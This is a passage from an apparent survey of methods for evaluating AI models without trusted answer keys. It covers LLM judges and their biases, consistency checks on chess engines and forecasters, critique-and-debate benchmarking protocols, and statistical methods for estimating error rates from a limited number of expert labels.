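Epoch AI recommends optimization tasks as another way to test models beyond human ability, because a program can measure the result and models can score higher than the best human. One of its examples, AlgoTune, measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. The test doesn't require a known best answer, but running time is a good measure only if the faster program still works correctly. Judging whether the code is readable would require another method.

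### Open problems with neither kind of check

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 unsolved problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. Models submit ordinary written solutions, and the benchmark uses no verifiers or formal proofs to check them. Instead, four other models judge each solution separately, without a reference answer, and their verdicts determine whether the problem is rated solved, partly solved or unsolved.

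This allows problems that are hard to formalize, and it gives credit for partial progress, which most verifiers do not. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 14.0% of problems judged solved. Its score ranged from 11.0% to 18.3% depending on the judge, and all four judges were among the seven models tested. The table totals the solutions each judge accepted from OpenAI's two models and from the other five.

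| Judge | Accepted from OpenAI's models (164 submissions) | Accepted from the others (410 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 19 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 | 22 |

Of all the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one from OpenAI, accepted the most solutions from OpenAI's models and by far the fewest from other developers' models. Goel and colleagues found that judges favor models that resemble them, which could explain this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol could also be the best judge, if it noticed errors in the other models' work that the other judges missed. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A verifier would avoid this problem because it gives the same result no matter who runs it.

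All four judges agreed that GPT-6 Astra had solved one problem, about how the error in an estimate by Linus Pauling shrinks, but they may all have missed the same gap in its argument.

Human referees are the obvious alternative. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tests models on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. In its second round, thirty experts refereed 39 written proofs, with two or three experts on each. They could assess novelty and exposition as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. But referees have to repeat all of this work whenever a new model comes out.

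## Checking by contradiction and by specific criticism

Human referees could judge more work if they had less to read. Two methods reduce the reading by looking only for evidence that an answer is wrong, and neither requires anyone to know the right answer. One checks whether a model's answers to related questions contradict each other. The other has models criticize each other's answers and asks a judge to rule on each criticism.

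### Changing the input in a known way

Software testers call the search for contradictions metamorphic testing. A tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then runs the program on both inputs and compares the results. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen and colleagues, who wanted a way around the oracle problem.

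Their standard example is a program that computes sines. Few people know the sine of 12 radians, but $\sin x = \sin(\pi - x)$ for every $x$, so the program should give the same result for 12 and for $\pi - 12$, which is about −8.858. A correct program returns −0.5366 both times. A program that mistakes radians for degrees returns 0.208 and −0.154, so at least one answer must be wrong.

Other bugs pass this test. A program that adds 0.1 to every sine returns −0.4366 for both inputs, so the two answers agree even though both are wrong.

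Benchmark makers can test their reference programs in the same way. RuleArena's tax program let the tax fall below zero when a person's credits exceeded it. Raising the credits in that case by \$100 should not have changed the amount owed, because the credits had already reduced the tax to zero, but the faulty program would have increased the refund from \$387 to \$487. To notice this, a tester would have needed to know the rule but not the correct amount. The conflicting labels on identical items in PolicyGuardBench are a simpler contradiction, because the input does not change.

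### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues used such checks on models whose individual decisions people cannot judge. They started with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often its rating changed when it should have stayed about the same.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 |
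|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Play the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Exchange the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because Fluri and colleagues generated those positions at random and recorded the largest difference among several versions of each board. Large contradictions were rare but could matter in play. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. That move allowed White to force checkmate, and after it was played, Leela estimated Black's chance at zero.

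Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also wrote a program to search for contradictions, which found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random positions can therefore be misleading.

They also found contradictions in Stockfish, another superhuman chess program. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study that found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. For each position, the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain depth. Hu and colleagues themselves tested six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model rated the two versions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of cases. The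 models often wrongly declared the rotated positions illegal.

Fluri and colleagues also checked forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if its score exceeded 0.2.

| What should hold | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
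| Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. The last check, Bayes' rule, looks the hardest partly because of how they scored it. They took the square root of the discrepancy, so a gap of 0.04 counted as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to a total 0.2 away from 1.

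Even people who disagree about bail decisions can agree that a longer criminal record should not improve a suspect's chances. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 suspects, made ten better or worse versions of each, and asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The check exposed bad decisions even though nobody could have constructed a correct answer for these cases.

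The result was more worrying in a test on human rights cases, where a model read the facts of each case and predicted whether a court would find a violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

Later researchers measured contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both at those odds and profit whoever wins. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a less obvious example. A model put the probability that a stock's return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations at 40.00%, between 0 and 1 at 38.33%, and between −1 and 1 at 81.67%. The first two should add up to the third,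 but they come to 78.33%. A trader who bought a \$1 bet on each narrow range and sold one on the wide range at those prices would make 3.34 cents whatever the stock did.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten kinds of check to test whether a model's forecasts contradict each other. A model failed a check if a bettor could profit from the contradiction at least as much as if the model had given an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the checks comparing forecasts for an event and its opposite.

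Paleka and colleagues also tested whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. One check on conditional probabilities was a good guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. The check on opposites had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. They acknowledge that part of the overall relationship arises because better models do better on both measures.

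Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern among 15 models. The ranking by consistency closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But a trader could have made about 100 times as much profit from the least consistent model as from the most consistent one, while all 15 models' Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The models therefore differed far more in the size of their contradictions than in their accuracy. Irrelevant details in the prompt could also make the contradictions ten times larger.

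### Consistent but wrong

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks, including the one on opposites. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and no set of questions could expose a contradiction in that forecaster's answers.

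More realistic forecasters have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction. The forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on the other checks. Training for accuracy also has uneven effects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced its contradictions by 15% overall, as measured by a trader's profit, but made it less consistent on opposites.

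*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) compared several ways of repairing contradictions in a GPT-5.1 forecaster's predictions. Two methods removed every contradiction of the kinds tested: moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set, which improved the Brier score by 2.8%, and having a language model reconcile them, which made it 4.0% worse. The largest improvement, 9.3%, came from a method that used a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast, but this method left some contradictions in place.

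All of these studies had to wait for events or use past ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, instead wrote questions with exactly computable probabilities. Suppose a model thinks that a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and that a report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. When asked directly how likely the report is to be true, the model should answer

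$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75.$$

Potash asked seven models for all of these probabilities separately and measured the gaps in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent, with an average gap of 0.26 between the direct answer and the calculated one. Yet Gemini's direct answers missed the truth by an average of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for GLM. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent model, but even where its answers almost agreed, they missed the truth by an average of 0.25, or about 6 percentage points near 50%.

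Large contradictions were still a useful warning. Within each model, the answers with the largest gaps had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those in answers with almost no gap. A benchmark maker without an answer key could use consistency to find suspicious answers, but should not use it as the score, because a developer could raise that score by making a model's mistakes agree with each other.

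### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Looking for contradictions requires related questions whose answers constrain each other. Marro and colleagues designed a protocol, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, that looks for errors within a single answer. It relies on witnesses. A witness is a short piece of evidence, such as a counterexample or a failed test, that proves a specific error and that a judge can check by reading only part of the answer. The protocol has five steps:

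1. One model, the benchmarker, writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model may criticize that answer, or argue that the question is ambiguous or otherwise faulty. A single successful criticism eliminates the question. This step, the feasibility gate, stops models from winning with impossible questions.
3. Another model, the answerer, tries the question. If it gives up, the benchmarker wins.
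4. The benchmarker either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or criticizes it and supplies a witness. It can argue that the answer is wrong or that it is too obscure to check.
5. The two models debate the criticism for up to five turns each, and the models not involved then vote on it. Their verdict stands if it is unanimous. Otherwise, people decide.

One disputed answer concerned operators, which generalize matrices. It mislabeled the formula for one measure of size, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, as the formula for another, the trace norm. For these operators, the trace norm adds up the sizes of the eigenvalues, while the Hilbert–Schmidt norm adds their squares and takes the square root. If the eigenvalues were 3 and 4, the trace norm would be 7 and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm would be 5. A judge could confirm the mistake by looking up one definition. The answerer conceded it,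 but the vote was not unanimous because GPT-3.5 voted to reject the criticism while writing that it was valid.

To turn the results into ratings, Marro and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates players' strengths from wins and losses. The probability that answerer $b$ succeeds on question $i$ from benchmarker $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_b - \alpha_a - \delta_{a,i})}} .$$

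Here $\beta_b$ is the answerer's strength, $\alpha_a$ is the benchmarker's strength, and $\delta_{a,i}$ accounts for some of a benchmarker's questions being harder than others. If these are 2, 1 and 0.5, the answerer has a 62% chance of succeeding. Fitting the model to the results gives all three values, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard.

### What the experiment found

Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. With seven answerers per question, there were 2,464 possible contests, of which 1,897 remained after the feasibility gate. Even with five attempts per area, GPT-3.5 produced a question that passed the gate in only 8 of the 44 areas, while the four strongest models succeeded in all of them. Computing cost about \$3,300, in addition to the 90 hours of human labeling.

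The answerers' ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. The protocol clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but these correlations are poor evidence that it can rank the best models correctly, because there is a wide gap between the four strongest of the eight models and the other four. On one of the competitions, AIME 2025, the top four scored at least 89% and the bottom four at most 20%. Placing the four strong models above the four weak ones, but ordering each group at random, would give an average correlation of 0.76.

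Marro and colleagues also tested the ratings by using them to predict the results of contests they had left out of the calculation. The predictions were right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result. This shows the ratings are stable, though any errors the critics regularly miss would be stable too.

In a further experiment, Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with models. They report that every model, including GPT-3.5, consistently agreed with people, and that the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 to 1. On the project's website, they conclude informally that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

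That conclusion seems premature. People had ruled on only 61 claims in the main experiment, and only 44 of these were criticisms of answerers' work. The other models had settled the rest, so changing who ruled on those few claims could hardly have affected a ranking based on 1,897 contests.

Judging may also have been easier than it will be in the future. The judges were told to treat a criticism as confirmed if the answerer conceded or fixed the problem, so a weak judge could sometimes reach the right verdict just by noticing that the answerer had given in. This would not help with a model that defended its mistakes persuasively, and it would mislead the judge if a model apologized for a correct answer.

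### Errors that the critics miss

The protocol's guarantee is one-sided. If a judge correctly confirms a witness, the answer contains an error. If no critic produces one, the answer has survived, but it may still be wrong. (A criticism for obscurity is different again, because a correct but badly explained answer can lose.)

Whether an answer survives criticism depends on who the critics are. Every other model could criticize the benchmarker's own answer at the feasibility gate, but afterwards only the benchmarker criticized the answerer's work. Benchmarkers accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers they received. Accepted answers counted as correct without going to a judge, so the answerer won even when the benchmarker had missed an error.

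The ratings cannot correct for this. When an answer survives, either the question was easy or the benchmarker missed a mistake. Marro and colleagues considered rating question writing and error finding separately, but the two explanations call for opposite changes to those ratings, and the result of the contest is the same in both cases. They therefore used one rating for both skills, which cannot distinguish a benchmarker that writes easy questions from one that misses errors.

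As evidence that critics are reliable, Marro and colleagues cite the critics' high rate of agreement with GPT-5.4. They also report F1 scores, which ignore cases where both the critic and GPT-5.4 give a negative verdict. Together, the agreement rates and F1 scores imply that there were almost no such cases. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the verdicts in this comparison were claims of error. If so, the critics seldom claimed errors that GPT-5.4 rejected, but the comparison cannot show how many errors they missed.

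Another analysis addresses missed errors more directly, by checking consistency across models instead of within one. GPT-5.4 compared answers that nobody had proved wrong, looking for pairs of answers to the same question that could not both be right. It found 160 incompatible pairs among 3,779 (4.2%). The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% when one of the answers came from GPT-3.5, but never above 0.4% among the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. It could also mean that strong models share mistakes, since two answers with the same error are compatible.

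Marro and colleagues accept that later critics may refute answers that survive now, and they consider this an advantage. Evaluators can run stronger critics on the same questions and recalculate the ratings, whereas an ordinary benchmark needs new questions once models have mastered the old ones. Marro and colleagues add that ordinary benchmarks also rely on imperfect substitutes for correctness, and that their own method at least makes the weakness explicit. This is a fair defense of the protocol as a way to correct old results. The defense is weaker for a new model that is stronger than every available critic, which is when evaluators would most need the protocol.

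### Answers without a short witness

Marro and colleagues limit their claims to subjects in which wrong answers usually have witnesses. They exclude subjective judgments and existence claims for which nobody can produce an example. But a wrong answer to even a simple factual question may have no short witness. Suppose a model says that 410 of ten thousand invoices were late, when the true number is 412. A critic can propose 412, but a judge would have to read all the invoices to decide between the two totals.

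Debate can sometimes solve this problem. The critic asks the answerer for separate totals for the first and second halves of the pile. These must add up to 410, so if 410 is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The critic challenges a wrong total, and the answerer has to divide that half again. After at most 14 divisions, only one invoice is in dispute, and the judge can read it. If the original total was right, an honest answerer can give correct numbers at every step and win. The judge needs to check only a few sums and one invoice.

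In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Marro and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras as theoretical support for their protocol. The proof shows that for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited computing power can settle a dispute between two more powerful debaters, even if the judge could not solve the problem alone.

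This does not guarantee that real models will find the errors. In the invoice example, the critic has to know which half contains the mistake, and if both models misread the same invoice, they will have nothing to dispute. The method also needs a claim that breaks down into smaller claims with definite answers. Dividing the question of whether to grant bail into smaller questions would probably leave the judge with several matters of opinion instead of one. Marro and colleagues used debate to clarify criticisms that already came with a witness, so their experiment did not test whether models can find an error by repeatedly dividing a claim.

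## Estimating the error rate from a limited number of expert checks

Critics and contradictions can expose particular errors in an answer key, but they don't show what share of its answers are wrong. To estimate that share, somebody reliable has to check a sample. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) mentions cancer specialists whose labeling costs up to \$500 an hour. Because checking can be this expensive, it matters how much a few expert checks can establish about thousands of unchecked answers.

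### What a random sample can establish

Suppose experts check 300 items chosen at random from a generated key and find no errors. If 1% of the key were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

The chance would be smaller at any higher error rate, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, $n$ clean items give an upper limit of roughly $3/n$. For the 50 MMEnterprise-Bench items in which annotators found no fault, the limit is 6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean items.

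Checking 300 items limits the possible error rate about as tightly for a key of a million answers as for one of ten thousand. Finding errors raises the upper limit on that rate, to about 1.6% for one error in 300 and 2.6% for three.

The experts also have to be right. If they overlook half of all errors, a clean sample of 300 only shows that the error rate is below 2%. And the limit applies only to the key as a whole. The error rate could be higher among very hard items, which may be the ones that separate the best models. If a tenth of the items are very hard, the sample will contain about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 only shows that fewer than about 10% of the hard answers are wrong.

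### Correcting a judge with known error rates

If an expert charged \$500 an hour and took half an hour per item, checking 300 items would cost \$75,000. A language model can judge the entire key for far less, but it makes mistakes, and they may all go in the same direction. A judge that is right 95% of the time can put the share of correct answers five points too high or too low, and the measured gap between two models can be off by ten points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, conclude that ranking models a point or two apart could require a judge that is right more than 99% of the time.

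An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for them. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of all answers, and that it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If $t$ is the true share of right answers, then

$$0.9\,t + 0.2\,(1-t) = 0.8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{0.8-0.2}{0.9-0.2} \approx 0.86.$$

The judge's own figure of 80% was too low because it rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

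The result is sensitive to the judge's assumed error rates. If the judge accepts only 85% of right answers, the same calculation gives 92%. Evaluators usually estimate these rates from a small set of items that experts have labeled, and any uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected result.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures how far the judge's average is off without needing the judge's error rates. The judge gives a verdict on every item, and experts label a small random sample. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 100, experts accept 86 answers and the judge accepts 81. The judge is five points too low on the sample, so the estimate is that experts would accept 85% of the whole key.

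With $j_i$ for the judge's verdict on item $i$ and $e_i$ for the experts' (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the estimate is

$$\hat t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (e_k - j_k),$$

where the first sum covers the items that only the judge has seen and the second covers the experts' sample. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the second term cancels any consistent bias. A bad judge only makes it less precise. Evaluators can also give the judge less weight, and with the best possible weight the estimate is never less precise than one from expert labels alone.

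The table compares these methods for the judge described above, with 100 expert labels and unlimited judge verdicts. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true value.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 3.5 |
| Correction with error rates estimated from the same labels | 4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 |
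| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 2.8 |

Here, the correction with estimated error rates does worse than ignoring the judge. Prediction-powered inference does better, but the improvement is small for a judge that is right 89% of the time.

To score models rather than audit a key, experts also have to label a new sample for each model. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge's bias can vary greatly between models, so a correction measured on one model is not reliable for another.

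### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the experts' work

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than the last row of the table, given random samples and yes-or-no verdicts. The most it can gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, $n$ expert labels become worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. In the table, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so 100 labels do the work of 160.

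Their main theorem shows that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers, then $\rho^2$ is at most ½. The judge can then at best halve the number of expert labels needed. Having the judge assess more items doesn't help, because the experts' sample limits how precisely anyone can measure the judge's bias.

The theorem also applies to an answer key. Suppose a key is 95% right, and a judge rejects every wrong answer along with an equal number of right ones. The judge is also right 95% of the time, and using it with 100 expert labels gives an estimate as precise as 190 expert labels would give alone. A judge that accepts everything is right 95% of the time too, but it adds no information. High agreement with experts therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. The limit is especially hard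 to beat when the key is good, because the judge has to be right more often than the key to have any chance of doing so.

Dorner and colleagues tested model judges on two popular benchmarks. The judges' yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of expert labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The gain was usually smaller, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the tested model. Letting the judge report probabilities helped a little.

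The theorem's limit has exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could make each expert label up to four times as useful. Such a judge is possible when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as in factoring, but a program can then usually do the checking. The limit also assumes that experts label a random sample. If they knew that the judge in the example had rejected every wrong answer, they could do better by checking only the 10% of items it rejected.

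### Tests with imperfect judges

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether an error rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses a judge but restricts the chance of passing a bad model to, say, 5%. First they convert the limit into a rejection rate for the judge. If the limit is 5%, and the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, then a model exactly at the limit would have

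$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 14\%$$

of its answers rejected. They then lower this threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With 100 expert labels, the allowance is about five points, so a model passes only if the judge rejects fewer than about 9% of its answers.

A model that is wrong 1% of the time would usually fail, because the judge would reject about 11% of its answers. A test using only the 100 expert labels would pass the same model about three times in four. Feng and colleagues worked out how good a judge must be for their test to beat expert labels alone. They found that even with better judges, all the practical methods fell well short of a test that used the judge's exact error rates.

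Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, narrow this uncertainty by keeping the judge's estimated error rates within bounds. Experts are still needed because their labels determine the bounds, which tighten as the number of labels grows. Bounds that exclude the true rates bias the result, but Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random error. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Treating items separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, about as much as 40% more labels would.

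### When a judge's bias cannot be measured

Many evaluators have judges compare pairs of answers instead of marking each one right or wrong. Judges often prefer longer or more elaborate answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone are not enough to correct for this preference by adding a term for length to the statistical model and subtracting its effect.

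Suppose each answer has a quality $\theta$ and a length $x$, and the judge's bias toward length is $c$. The judge's choices then depend only on the total $\theta + cx$ for each answer. If a long answer keeps beating a short one, it may be better, or the judge may just like long answers. For any number $\delta$,

$$(\theta + \delta x) + (c - \delta)\,x = \theta + cx,$$

so an evaluator can shift any amount from bias to quality without changing a single prediction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help at all.

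Statistical software will still report a "debiased" score, but the calculation assumes that quality and length are unrelated. When good answers tend to be longer, the correction also removes some of their credit for quality. It improved rankings on one public benchmark and worsened them on two others.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest two remedies. An evaluator can have the judge compare short and long versions of the same content. If the rewriting leaves the quality unchanged, any difference must come from the judge. Alternatively, an evaluator can use a few items of known quality to test whether the correction helps. With at least ten such items, this test led to no wrong approvals in 6,000 decisions, though the researchers claim only that the true rate of wrong approvals is at most 6%.

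### Sending experts to the suspicious items

Experts find more errors per hour if they start with the items most likely to be wrong. They can choose these items using item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It describes how the chance of giving the recorded answer changes with the test-taker's ability. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to give the recorded answer when it is correct, but often less likely when it is wrong.

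Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the formula

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of giving the recorded answer goes from $c$ for very weak models to $d$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. An item looks suspicious if $d = 0$ fits better, because then the strongest models almost never give the recorded answer.

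They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, leaving aside items with no clear best answer. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%. However, they used GPT-5.4 to decide which keys were wrong, based on the judgments of other strong models. Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves and found that its verdicts sometimes supported the recorded answer when the item was ambiguous.

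The method flagged 874 items in total. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of them wrong or ambiguous, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. But there were more than 18,000 unflagged items, so that 3% amounts to over 500 faulty items. The method therefore found only slightly more than half of the items that GPT-5.4 considered faulty.

The method also cannot distinguish a wrong key from a correctly keyed question with a tempting wrong answer. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the tempting answer, their responses show the same pattern that a wrong key produces. If every model repeats the key's mistake, no pattern reveals it. Before fitting the formula, Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items on which all the language models gave the same answer.

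*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* tested a related method, which flagged questions whose results did not correlate with those on other questions. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of those questions were faulty. Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) overstates this by giving 84% as the result across all nine. The method also needs results from many models. The paper recommends 60 to 80 from at least ten organizations, which the maker of a new benchmark may not be able to run.

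### Estimating an error rate from a targeted search

To estimate the error rate of the whole key, experts must also check some unsuspicious items and weight the results. Suppose a method flags 500 of 10,000 items. Experts check 100 of the flagged items and find 80 errors, then check 200 of the others and find 2. The estimated error rate is

$$\frac{500 \times 0.80 + 9{,}500 \times 0.01}{10{,}000} \approx 5\%.$$

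Pooling the 300 checks without weights would have given 27%.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the same principle to check whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. A judge can direct experts to suspicious items, as long as every item they might need to label has some minimum chance of being selected. The result then remains valid even if the judge is biased or hostile, although such a judge can waste the experts' time.

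The paper saves more labels by ignoring items on which the two versions agree. Both versions score the same on those items whatever the right answer is, so only the other items can affect the difference between their scores. If the versions give the same answer to 90% of the questions, experts need to check only the remaining 10%. This shows which version is better and by how much, but not how good either one is, because it doesn't count the mistakes they share.

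To estimate how well a judge agrees with experts, Unell and colleagues draw 20 random subsets of items and keep the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Experts then label that subset. This reduced the number of labels needed by 32.5%, but it assumes that a subset that is representative of the judge's agreement with other models is also representative of its agreement with experts.

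### When experts can label only the easier items

All of these methods need some trusted labels, but on hard-to-judge tasks experts may be able to label only the easier items. The labeled sample is then no longer random, and correcting for this requires a further assumption. In HLE-Verified, experts could not settle 689 questions. Even if the error rate on the other questions were known exactly, the rate for the full set could fall anywhere in a range of nearly 28 percentage points.

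A judge's error rates may change with difficulty too. Suppose the judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers on easy items accepts 60% of them on hard ones, where mistakes are more convincing. If it accepts 80% of the answers to hard items, and still accepts 90% of the right ones, then only

$$\frac{0.8-0.6}{0.9-0.6} \approx 67\%$$

are right, not 86%. An evaluator who had measured the judge on easy items would have no sign that anything was amiss.

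### Using agreement between people

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, try to determine whether a model is more accurate than the average human annotator when the right answers are unknown. Their method compares an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

The upper limit comes from how often annotators agree with each other. If two people are each right with probability $p$, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least $p^2$ of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so

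$$p \le \sqrt{\text{agreement}}.$$

If annotators agree on 81% of items, for example, their average accuracy is at most 90%.

The lower limit is the model's rate of agreement with the annotators' combined answer, such as their majority vote. This requires a stronger assumption, that when the combined answer is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. Matches on wrong answers then cannot outnumber the cases where the model is right and the combined answer is wrong, so the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement.

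On a set of sentence pairs like those in Kohli's study of judges, the annotators were at most 90.4% accurate, and the best model agreed with their combined answer 91.9% of the time. Under the two assumptions, Xu, Walder and Xu were more than 99.9% confident that this model had outperformed the average annotator. No model came close to passing the same test on a task with five grades of sentiment.

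The second assumption is doubtful for models that learn from people. A model trained on human labels may learn human mistakes, and it would then agree with people more often than it is correct. Xu, Walder and Xu tested their assumptions by having people and models pick out the most common color or shape in computer-generated images, and both assumptions held. But those models learned to detect objects in images whose contents were set by a program, so they had little opportunity to learn human mistakes. The researchers recommend collecting a few trusted labels wherever possible to check the assumptions, but such labels are scarce for tasks that people cannot judge.

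The method also loses power as tasks get harder. If people guess at random among four options, they agree 25% of the time, so the upper limit on their accuracy is 50%. A perfect model would match their combined answer only about 25% of the time, so it could not pass. The method can certify that a model is somewhat better than people at tasks they do well, but not that it succeeds at tasks they cannot do.

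### Waiting for outcomes

Instead of asking experts, evaluators can sometimes wait for an outcome, such as the result of a game, the event that a forecast was about or a proof of an open conjecture. This assumes that the outcome reflects the quality of the answer. A single event is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was accurate. Even 100 independent events, each with a true probability of 70%, would give a success rate with a standard error of nearly five percentage points. The result of a game is clearer, but a player can win despite making a bad move.

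Evaluators must also assume that the items with outcomes resemble the rest. Conjectures settled within a year are probably easier than those that stay open, and some items, such as decisions to refuse bail, never get an outcome. While evaluators wait for outcomes, the models that gave the answers go out of date.

An evaluator can also get trusted labels by constructing hard items with known answers. The evaluator then mixes in some wrong answers and measures how often the judge accepts the correct and incorrect ones. No expert has to solve anything, but the estimate is accurate only if the judge errs about as often on constructed items as on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues' critic had a larger advantage over people on planted bugs than on natural ones, so error rates measured this way may be too low.

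## Whether scores on synthetic items carry over to real tasks

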